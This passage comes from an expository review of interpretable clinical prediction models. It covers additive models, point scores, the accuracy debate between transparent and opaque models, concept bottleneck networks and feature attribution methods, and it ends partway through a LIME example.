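The fitting program builds the curves from small decision trees, each using a single input. It takes the inputs in turn, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds the tree to that input's curve, and repeats the cycle many times. It then ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they could explain. Cross-validation, which tests each choice on patients left out of the fitting, determines how many pairs to keep. The pneumonia model kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms. The researchers fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the training patients,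 averaged the results, and used the spread between versions to draw error bars. They also shifted each term so that its average over the training patients was zero, so a value above zero indicates a higher risk than average.

They fitted a second additive model to the records of 195,901 hospital patients to predict which would return within 30 days. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
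|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The pneumonia models' AUROCs differ by less than 0.02. Much of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression came from its finer curves. The regression used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ten age bands. When the researchers restricted the additive model to the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. The table doesn't include a neural network, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

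### Finding and editing the asthma term

The graph for asthma had only two positions, yes and no, and the score for "yes" was below zero. The additive model had reproduced the old pattern, and it was visible in the graph.

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents software for making such edits on the graph itself. Its example deletes the asthma effect, which leaves asthma patients with an average risk, and the paper calls this edit conservative because their true risk may be higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes adding an input for earlier treatment and refitting the model, expecting that asthma by itself would then raise the risk. This could work if enough asthma patients had gone without the treatment. If nearly all of them received it, its effect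 cannot be separated from that of asthma using the data.

Deleting the asthma term from a fitted model is different from refitting the model without asthma. A refitted model could still identify many of the asthma patients from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also inputs, and lower their predicted risk.

The available test data cannot confirm that an edit is right. Asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so the edited model will probably predict their deaths less accurately than the original. The reason for the edit comes from medical knowledge, which would also have to determine the size of any positive asthma term.

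Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the cause, and recommended further investigation. The 1990s team had not recognised either problem, although they had readable models of the same data.

The heart rate graph exposed a fault in the records. The heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients because the database used zero for both "normal" and "not measured". No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve over that range was not based on any data, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model with real heart rates.

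The readmission model was much harder to read because it had 4,456 terms. It was decomposable, in the sense given earlier, but not simulatable. The researchers therefore looked at three patients and sorted the terms by how much each one raised that patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% risk of readmission, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7. A doctor could recognise from this list a patient whose cancer was not responding well. But a wrong term could go unnoticed in such a model if it rarely came near the top of any patient's list.

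### Point scores fitted as whole numbers

Another way to make a model readable is to limit its size before fitting it. The point scores described earlier are small additive models of this kind. Experts have often chosen the points directly, and statisticians have often obtained them by rounding the weights of a fitted logistic regression.

Rounding a regression's weights to whole numbers can badly distort its predictions. Suppose each of five findings has a weight of 0.4. All five round to zero, although a patient with all five has 7.4 times the odds of a patient with none. Dividing every weight by 0.4 before rounding would turn each of these into 1, but a sixth finding with a weight of 0.6 would become 1.5, which must be rounded to 1 or 2. Because rounding treats each weight separately, the other points do not change to offset the error.

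RiskSLIM, a method by the computer scientists Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, searches for the best whole-number points directly. It minimises

average loss + C × (number of findings used)

where the loss is the same as for logistic regression, without the penalty on large weights, and every weight must be a whole number within a set range, such as −5 to 5. The second part charges a fixed price C for each finding with non-zero points, so a finding stays in the score only if it improves the fit by more than that price. Researchers can add conditions of their own, such as a maximum of five findings.

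With 20 candidate findings and 11 possible values for each, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible scores, too many to try one by one. The program divides them into groups and calculates a limit below which each group's total cannot fall. If that limit is worse than the best score found so far, the program discards the whole group. When no groups remain, it has proved that no other score does better on those data under those conditions. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation in which RiskSLIM had consistently better calibration and AUROC than conventional approaches.

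The best-known medical example is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring* describes how researchers fitted it to 5,427 recordings of more than six hours each. The score has six items. Brief potentially ictal rhythmic discharges (short bursts of rhythmic activity) add 2 points, while an earlier seizure and four other EEG patterns add 1 point each.

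| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

Each of these risks equals 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total points)). Every point therefore multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7, and the 2 points for rhythmic bursts multiply them by 7.4. The odds ratio for the bursts was much higher, at 18.8, probably because patients with bursts often have other items on the list, which add their own points.

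A doctor can add up the score in seconds but needs specialist training to recognise the patterns. Specialists have since divided the rhythmic bursts into definite and possible ones, which the original study did not do. Researchers have also applied the score to other kinds of recording. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, used it on 670 routine EEGs and found that seizures were most frequent in patients whose EEG contained rhythmic bursts or a seizure. This is consistent with the extra point the score gives for the bursts. But doctors had ordered more than three-quarters of these EEGs because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness, so the risks in the table may not apply to such patients.

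### Steps at round numbers

Additive models can also point to doctors' habits. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several generalized additive models (GAMs) to the records of 24,508 intensive care patients. In the tree-based models' curves, the risk of death rose with high systolic blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. The researchers think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these numbers, so patients just above one of them do better than patients just below.

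If so, the dips suggest how to improve care. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* explains that guidelines often set thresholds at easily remembered numbers. For example, two intensive care risk calculators, APACHE II and SOFA, both use a creatinine threshold of 3.5 mg/dL. If the best threshold for a treatment is lower than the round number, patients whose values fall between the two miss a treatment that would have reduced their risk.

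Chang and colleagues found another step in the curve for a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Risk dropped sharply at exactly 332. Hospitals had usually not measured this in healthier patients, and someone preparing the data had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332. The drop came from these healthier patients, who had all been given the same value.

The explanation for the drop at 332 is convincing, but the blood pressure dips may not be real. In a further test, the researchers kept the patients' real inputs but simulated their outcomes from a model with a smooth blood pressure curve. The tree-based methods still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, two of the three places where they had found dips in the real data. The dips therefore need confirmation from records of patients' treatment.

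### Different curves from the same data

The test was part of a larger comparison, in which Chang and colleagues fitted additive models to ten datasets with different algorithms. The four best algorithms had average AUROCs between 0.864 and 0.866 but produced different curves. One of them fits splines, which are too smooth to capture the sudden drop at 332. Its curve bent between 300 and 600 instead, which underestimated the risk of patients in that range. Another, FLAM, penalises every change between neighbouring values, which favours flat stretches. It captured the drop at 332 but not the blood pressure dips.

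With simulated outcomes, the researchers knew the true curves and could measure how closely each algorithm recovered them. Each algorithm did better when the outcomes came from a model of its own kind, so they scored each by its worst result across outcomes simulated from five kinds of model, on a scale where 0 is the worst algorithm and 100 the best. On the pneumonia data, FLAM scored 64 and a version of the tree-based method that Caruana had used scored 40. A good AUROC is poor evidence that the curves are right, since splines scored only 4 but had an AUROC of 0.852 on the real outcomes, almost the same as the 0.853 of the other two.

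Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall, partly because they can represent sudden steps. Comparing several kinds of additive model is a sensible precaution, but it will not settle every case. If a step appears with trees but not with splines, it may be real or an artifact of the tree-based method.

### Inputs that share the credit

Even a single algorithm has to make arbitrary choices when inputs overlap. In the pneumonia data, ten inputs each record whether a patient has a particular disease, such as asthma, and another input is the number of those diseases the patient has. Asthma therefore affects the prediction twice, through its own term and through the count.

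If the asthma term is −0.2 and each extra disease adds 0.1 through the count, asthma changes a patient's log-odds by −0.1 in total. Adding 0.3 to all ten disease terms and subtracting 0.3 per disease from the count curve would leave every patient's prediction the same. But the asthma term would become +0.1, and each extra disease would contribute −0.2 through the count. The asthma graph would then make asthma look dangerous, so a doctor checking it would find nothing wrong, although the model would still give asthma patients a lower risk. The only warning would be a strange downward slope in the count curve. Which version people see depends on how the fitting program divides the effect between the disease terms and the count.

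Correlated inputs can also hide unfairness. On data about criminal defendants, Chang and colleagues compared a program that takes the inputs in turn with one that always picks the most useful input next. The two models' overall errors differed by less than 0.5%, but race had a clear effect in the first model and almost none in the second, probably because correlated inputs had absorbed it. A flat graph for race or sex therefore does not show that a model treats the groups alike.

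### Telling an error from a surprising truth

Like the weights in the vaccination example, a curve shows an association, not the effect of a treatment, and it can change when researchers add or remove other inputs. A reader needs knowledge from outside the graph to decide whether a term is an error. People spotted the asthma term because every doctor knows that asthma is a lung disease, but a layperson might not have questioned it.

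Medical knowledge is most useful for spotting a model's errors when a term has the wrong sign. A disease might triple the odds of death without treatment but raise them by only 20% in the data, because hospitals treat it well. Its graph would show increased risk, as expected, so few doctors would question it, but the model would badly underestimate the danger of sending those patients home.

Readers may also "correct" a pattern that is real. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, risk jumped at ages 67 and 86 and fell above 100. They thought the first jump might reflect changes in health insurance or activity after retirement, and the second might be an artefact or the result of doctors treating people over 85 differently. They thought the fall above 100 was probably overfitting, since few patients were that old, but also mentioned that people who live that long may be unusually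 robust.

*GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the editing software, uses a similar model in which the risk of death rises by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. Its suggested edit replaces the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line, because doctors expect risk to increase gradually. This improves the model if the jump is an artefact, but if the jump occurs because doctors treat people over 85 less aggressively, the edit makes the predictions worse and removes the evidence of a problem in their care. The graph looks the same in both cases, and the paper notes that finding the true effect of age would take further causal analysis.

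### How often inspection misses errors

These case reports show that reading a model can expose a dangerous pattern, but not how often readers miss one. Measuring that would require knowing how many misleading terms a model contains, which nobody knows for the pneumonia model. The chest pain and lung disease terms went unrecognised for about twenty years, which shows that a capable team with readable models can miss misleading terms. Researchers are also more likely to publish a striking discovery than an inspection that found nothing, even if that inspection missed a problem.

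The cases are also not fully independent, because Ambrosino, Cooper, Caruana, Chang and their colleagues all used the same 14,199 pneumonia patients, and Caruana co-wrote three of the four papers. A better way to estimate the miss rate would be to plant known errors in several models and measure what share of them doctors miss.

Reading a model also cannot establish that it is safe to use. That requires a trial, such as one with 1,743 pneumonia patients that Cooper and colleagues mentioned in their 2005 paper. In that trial, giving clinicians the output of a model that predicted mortality reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

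## Accuracy comparisons and the case for preferring transparent models

The pneumonia team chose logistic regression over more accurate neural networks because they could interpret it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) makes the best-known argument for transparent models, which is that hospitals seldom have to give up accuracy to use them.

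### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first premise is that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. This is clearest for a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one. If a surrogate matched the original on every patient, a hospital could discard the original and use the surrogate. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 90% of patients misrepresents it on the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

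Even a surrogate that makes the same predictions as the original model may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race contributed, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a score that used only those two could have produced the same result.

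The premise is weaker for explanations with narrower claims. "This patient's risk would be below 10% if her oxygen saturation were 94%" can be exactly true of a model, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Rudin objects that such statements leave out too much for a doctor who wants to combine the prediction with other information. A more accurate premise would be that a post-hoc explanation is either wrong for some cases or incomplete, although many feature attributions have also proved unfaithful in computational tests.

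Her second premise is that transparent models are often as accurate as opaque ones, particularly when the data are a table of meaningful inputs such as age and blood pressure. She had worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. She also points out that a widely copied graph showing accuracy falling as explainability rises, from the American defence research agency DARPA, was not based on data.

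Rudin concludes that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions. Another reason to use them is that short models leave less room for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of its forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5% of forms for a five-item score.

Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. She accepts that some applications may need an opaque model, though she had not encountered one, and that transparent models can take more computation and expertise to build.

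Because the second premise includes the word "often", the conclusion applies only to tasks where a transparent model is as accurate as an opaque one. For other tasks, someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for transparency.

### Many models that are almost equally good

Rudin's explanation for why transparent models keep up starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of near-equal models as

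R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the set of models being considered, L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the researchers will tolerate. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), the tolerance typically corresponds to a drop in accuracy of 1–3%. That may be too large in medicine, since one percentage point means 100 more wrong classifications among 10,000 patients.

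Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted seven kinds of model to data on loan defaults. Six of them had AUROCs between 0.789 and 0.806, and a transparent additive model had the highest. A decision tree with only seven leaves was about 72% accurate, much like the opaque models. But the models relied on different inputs. Scrambling an external estimate of credit risk increased the boosted trees' error by 18% and the additive model's by only 1%.

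To conclude that at least one of many good models is simple, the theory must also assume that simple models can approximate complex ones. Every possible model can be pictured as a point on a map, with similar models close together. If no point is more than a kilometre from a simple model, every circle with a radius of one kilometre contains a simple model, because there is one within a kilometre of its centre. A region of good models that contains a whole circle of this size therefore includes at least one simple model, and a region that contains five separate circles includes at least five.

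Noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the region of good models. An outcome is noisy if patients with identical records can have different outcomes, as with death within 30 days. Rudin and colleagues, drawing on *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), explain that noise makes a model's error on new patients harder to predict from its error on the training data, so complex models overfit more easily. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share come close to the best one.

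Researchers usually can't measure the whole set of models with near-best accuracy, but Semenova and colleagues suggest a sign of a large set that is easy to check. If very different algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a transparent model.

The inference fails when a complicated rule determines every label exactly. Rudin and colleagues say that the set of good models can then be extremely small. They use this to explain why a simple model loses accuracy when it imitates an opaque one, even when a simple model fitted to real outcomes is as accurate as the opaque model. The opaque model's outputs have no noise, so the imitation has to reproduce every detail, whereas a model of real patients can ignore details that were due to chance. Rudin's two premises are therefore compatible, because a simple model can imitate a network poorly and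 still predict deaths as well as the network does.

It also fails when simple models cannot approximate the good complex ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) contrasts noisy problems with computer vision, where the image determines the label, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. But noise alone does not ensure that a simple model can perform well. Predicting survival from a chest X-ray is noisy, yet a short formula using individual pixels would still be hopeless.

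Even if a simple model exists, finding the best small decision tree or point score is computationally hard in the worst case, although modern programs often do it in seconds or minutes.

### Comparisons on patient records

The evidence available in 2019 on tables of patient data supported Rudin's second premise. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. The reviewers found 282 comparisons of AUROC and asked five questions about the fairness of each, such as whether the researchers had tested the models properly and given both the same predictors. They rated a comparison as having a high risk of bias if any answer was unclear or showed a problem.

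The reviewers measured differences on the logit scale, log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The last column converts these differences back to the AUROC scale, assuming logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.80.

| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Advantage of machine learning, logit scale (95% interval) | Equivalent AUROC for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |
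| High | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86) |

Machine learning therefore did better only where the comparison might have been unfair. But the review did not quite compare transparent with opaque models, because it counted single decision trees as machine learning, and these did worse than the other algorithms. Nearly all the neural networks had only one hidden layer, and the median study had only 1,250 patients. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the review did not examine whether sample size or the number of predictors explained the differences, and that 79% of the studies did not report calibration.

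Newer opaque models include TabPFN, a large neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given the records of past patients and of a new one, it makes a prediction for the new patient without further fitting. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2.5 with twelve older methods on twelve clinical tasks, which had between 788 and 139,528 patients each. TabPFN did better than the best older method on two tasks and worse on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUROC.

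This result gives Rudin less support than it appears to. Boosted trees were the best older method on eleven tasks and a random forest on the other, and both are opaque. Logistic regression and single decision trees were among the twelve methods but never came first. The researchers did not include an additive model, the obvious transparent competitor.

Other recent tests suggest that the best opaque method depends on the data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a later version, TabPFN-3, scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset, while a boosted-tree program scored 0.828. On the intensive care database MIMIC, the boosted trees scored higher, with 0.819 to TabPFN-3's 0.792. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* placed TabPFN and boosted trees in the top group across eight hospital datasets. Most of the other deep networks for tables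 were unstable, and some performed worse than simple baselines.

Logistic regression sometimes trails by a wider margin. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* compared three methods using the same ten predictors. The average AUROC was 0.822 for TabPFN, 0.787 for a random forest and 0.728 for logistic regression. The sample was small and the results varied a lot between test folds, so the true gap could be much smaller.

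Simulation is the most informative test of calibration, because researchers know each patient's true risk only in simulated data. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared three pretrained networks, including TabPFN-3.5, with a penalised logistic regression. In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, the calibration errors of TabPFN-3.5 and the regression were equivalent within a margin fixed in advance. TabPFN-3.5 was better in the other four, which all had 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%. But the margins were wide, and in 12 scenarios even a perfect model would have counted as equivalent to the regression. In a further 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the pretrained networks were better than the regression in 25–38% and worse in none.

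Transparent models were not reliably well calibrated either. With 200 patients, an additive model had the largest calibration errors of all the methods. With 3,000 patients and an outcome rate of 3%, Ebrahim obtained a well-calibrated model from at most half of the samples, whether using the regression or a pretrained network.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study of transparent methods, tested nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on a total of 216 datasets from many fields. For numbers, boosted additive models performed best, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. For yes-or-no outcomes, which are more common in clinical prediction, additive models performed slightly better than the other methods, which had overlapping results except for one that did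 poorly. The researchers could not predict which method would win from the size or structure of a dataset. A program that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method with similar accuracy, but took about 100 times as long.

This overlap is to be expected if many models are almost equally good. However, Billa and colleagues did not compare these methods with opaque ones, so the study can guide the choice among transparent models but does not show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using them instead of opaque models.

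For patient records, then, the accuracy premise roughly holds. The differences are usually small, but an opaque model came first in several of the 2026 tests, so it isn't safe to assume that logistic regression will match one. Rudin would object that logistic regression is too simple to represent transparent models. Additive models are more flexible, and the one fitted to the pneumonia patients did slightly better than boosted trees. She recommends measuring what opaque models can achieve and then trying to match it with modern transparent methods, which clinical studies whose only transparent model is logistic regression have not really done.

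### Why pixels and words resist simple models

Images are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. For example, in a strip of three pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), a nodule might appear as one bright pixel and two dark ones.

| Strip | Nodule? |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | no |
| 1 0 0 | yes |
| 0 1 0 | yes |
| 0 0 1 | yes |
| 1 1 1 | no |

Suppose a model gives each pixel a weight, adds up the weights of the bright pixels and answers "yes" if the total exceeds some threshold. The all-dark strip scores zero and has no nodule, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold on its own, because a nodule can be in any of the three places. But then the three weights together also exceed it, so any weights that detect every nodule also make the model wrongly find one in the all-bright strip. Giving each pixel its own curve doesn't help, because a curve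 over two brightness levels amounts to a weight.

The model has to compare neighbouring pixels at every position, as the early layers of an image network do. A real X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 inputs, and the nodule can vary in size, shape and contrast. A sparse model would keep only a few pixels, which makes the nodule harder to detect. Rudin accepts that sparsity "in pixel space does not make sense".

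Word order causes a similar problem in free text. "No effusion, pneumonia present" and "No pneumonia, effusion present" contain the same four words, so a model that adds a weight for each word must give both reports the same risk of pneumonia. Giving weights to pairs of neighbouring words too would fix this example, but there are very many possible pairs, and many negations span whole sentences.

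Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions to their preference for transparent models, including cases where building one is impractical. For images, however, Rudin thinks designers can build some transparency into the network itself, either by making it compare parts of an image with stored examples or by making it output its findings before it gives an answer.

### Concept bottleneck networks

A concept bottleneck network works in two stages. A deep network first turns the image x into scores for findings that people have named, and a second, usually simple, model predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

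c = g(x), then p = f(c)

For a knee X-ray, c might contain scores for bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and f might be a weighted sum that gives the severity of arthritis. The second stage can be as readable as a point score. The first stage remains opaque, but a radiologist can check its output against the image. If the network has missed a bone spur, the radiologist can correct that score and recalculate the prediction.

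Training such a network takes images that experts have labelled with the findings as well as the outcome. Designers can train the two stages separately, or train them together to minimise

error in the outcome + λ × error in the findings

where λ sets how much the findings matter. A small λ lets the network sacrifice accurate findings for a better final prediction.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested the design on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. On the X-rays, the jointly trained network had a typical error of about 0.42 of a severity grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. When choosing among 200 bird species, the jointly trained network was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with about 17.5% for the ordinary network. Training the stages separately raised the error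 to about 24%. These results are several years old and the networks were small by current standards, but they show that any loss of accuracy depends on the task and on how well the listed findings cover what matters for the prediction.

The findings may also carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the network gives one knee a bone spur score of 0.91 and another 0.93. A radiologist would read both as "yes". But if joint training has led the network to score X-rays from a hospital with sicker patients slightly higher, the second stage can use the extra 0.02 to identify the hospital. The weight for bone spurs then partly reflects the hospital, so the model is less decomposable than it looks.

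Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their network had only two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For the other digits, where both answers should be "no", a second model could still use the scores to tell odd from even better than chance.

Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of this hidden information. It also removes legitimate information about how certain a finding is, so accuracy usually falls. Part of the accuracy reported for concept networks may therefore depend on leakage, and a fair comparison would also include accuracy with rounded scores.

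### London's and Hatherley's positions

A hospital may therefore have to choose between accuracy and transparency, especially for images. Alex John London, the philosopher whose comparison with drugs Grote discussed, thinks it should choose accuracy unless good evidence shows that a simpler model benefits patients in some other way. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still do not fully understand lithium.

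Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy benefits patients only through what doctors do with a prediction. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing the program perform well. Experts are especially prone to this, as are people who find the program opaque. Patients may therefore do better with a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand and use than with an opaque one that doctors ignore. Hatherley and colleagues add that designers should take doctors' preference for models they understand into account, even if it is a prejudice, because patients don't benefit from a model that doctors don't use.

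They also point out that accuracy is not always what doctors most want. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted a system only to direct their attention to suspicious areas, which they would judge themselves.

The comparison with drugs supports London's argument less than it first appears to, because drug trials measure what happens to patients. A high AUROC is more like a laboratory result, since it does not show whether using the model helps patients. An opaque model that had reduced deaths in a good trial would be much closer to aspirin, and Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban such models.

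But their own argument has the same gap. They argue that a less accurate, interpretable system may serve patients better in some conditions, and that nobody can usually tell in advance whether it will. This is enough to reject a rule of always choosing the more accurate model, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular transparent model will make up for its lower accuracy. Showing that it will requires evidence about how doctors respond to the model.

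### When a higher AUROC changes decisions

If a transparent model is less accurate, how much that matters depends on the treatment decision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. A transparent model puts 600 patients in a low-risk group, of whom 12 (2%) have the disease, and 400 in a high-risk group, of whom 88 (22%) have it. Its AUROC is 0.77.

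Opaque model A divides the high-risk group into 200 patients with a risk of 32% and 200 with a risk of 12%. This raises the AUROC to 0.81, but both groups are above the threshold, so doctors treat the same people. Opaque model B divides the high-risk group into 300 patients with a risk of 28% and 100 with a risk of 4%. Its AUROC is also 0.81, but the 100 lower-risk patients fall below the threshold and avoid treatment, and only 4 of them have the disease.

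Decision curve analysis, which Hu and colleagues recommend, weighs these results against each other. Its measure is

net benefit = sick patients treated − healthy patients treated × t / (1 − t)

where t is the threshold. A threshold of 10% implies that treating one sick patient is worth treating nine healthy ones unnecessarily, so each healthy patient treated costs one-ninth of a point.

| Model | AUROC | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit per 1,000 |
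|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 0.77 | 88 | 312 | 53.3 |
| Opaque A | 0.81 | 88 | 312 | 53.3 |
| Opaque B | 0.81 | 84 | 216 | 60.0 |
| Opaque A, all risks halved | 0.81 | 64 | 136 | 48.9 |

In the last row, bad calibration halves every predicted risk. The predictions for 200 patients fall from 12% to 6%, so doctors stop treating them, and the model with the higher AUROC is then worse than the transparent one.

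Net benefit also depends on the risk threshold for treatment. If doctors treated only patients with a risk of at least 15%, model A would let them avoid treating 200 patients with a 12% risk, and its net benefit would be 40.0, compared with 32.9 for the transparent model.

*Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, a study of acute kidney injury, reports that TabPFN had a higher net benefit than the alternative models over a broad range of thresholds. This is better evidence for an opaque model than a higher AUROC alone, though net benefit is still calculated on the assumption that doctors follow the predictions.

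In the invented example, London's objection to the transparent model does not apply if the hospital's alternative is model A, at least at the 10% threshold, but it does if the alternative is model B. To make up for this, doctors using the transparent model would have to gain the equivalent of about seven more sick patients treated per 1,000, by spotting its mistakes or by following it when they would have ignored model B.

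## Feature attributions and heat maps under theorems and computational tests

A hospital that chooses an opaque model for its accuracy can still add a post-hoc explanation, usually a feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. On an X-ray, the attribution is shown as a heat map, with the brightest colours over the regions rated most important. A heat map can look convincing even when it misrepresents the model, so researchers have used theorems and computational tests to check how well these explanations reflect what a model does.

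### Gradient heat maps and Grad-CAM

The simplest heat map shows how sensitive a network's score is to each pixel. If S is the score for pneumonia and xⱼ is the brightness of pixel j, the value for that pixel is the slope

∂S / ∂xⱼ

A pixel's slope is the change in S per unit of brightness when that pixel changes very slightly and the rest of the image stays the same. Software computes the slopes for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the layers, then colours each pixel by the size of its slope.

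A slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the score equals the brightness of a spot up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At a brightness of 2 the slope is zero, so the map leaves the spot dark, although erasing the spot would cut the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a variant, averages the slope along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies it by the change in brightness. Here the average slope is 0.5 and the change is 2, so the spot gets a value of 1. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces sharp, detailed pictures.

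Grad-CAM works with larger regions. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. The software averages the slope of S over all the cells of feature map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, and then calculates

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose Grad-CAM combines two feature maps with four cells each. The first has the values 4, 0, 1 and 0 and a weight of 0.5, and the second has the values 0, 3, 1 and 0 and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sums are 2, −0.6, 0.3 and 0. Grad-CAM replaces the negative sum with zero and stretches the grid over the X-ray, so the quarter of the image under the first cell is brightest. Real grids are finer, but common networks still reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7. Each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to show the outline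 of a small nodule.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME and Shapley values only require running the model, so they work for any kind of model. LIME makes altered copies of one case, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple surrogate model to those predictions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give the quantity that the fit minimises as

Σ (f(x′) − g(x′))² π(x′) + Ω(g)

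Here f is the original model, g is the surrogate, and each x′ is an altered copy of the original case. The factor π gives more weight to copies close to that case, and Ω penalizes the complexity of g, measured for example by its number of non-zero weights.

The invented point score for pneumonia can stand in for the opaque model. The 78-year-old patient with new confusion and low oxygen had 6 points and a risk of 20%. Switching each of her three findings on or off gives eight versions of her case.

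| Findings switched on | Points | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% |
| Oxygen | 1 | 2% |
| Age | 2 | 8% |
| Confusion | 3 | 8% |
| Age, oxygen | 3 | 8% |
| Confusion, oxygen | 4 | 8% |
| Age, confusion | 5 | 20% |
| All three | 6 | 20% |

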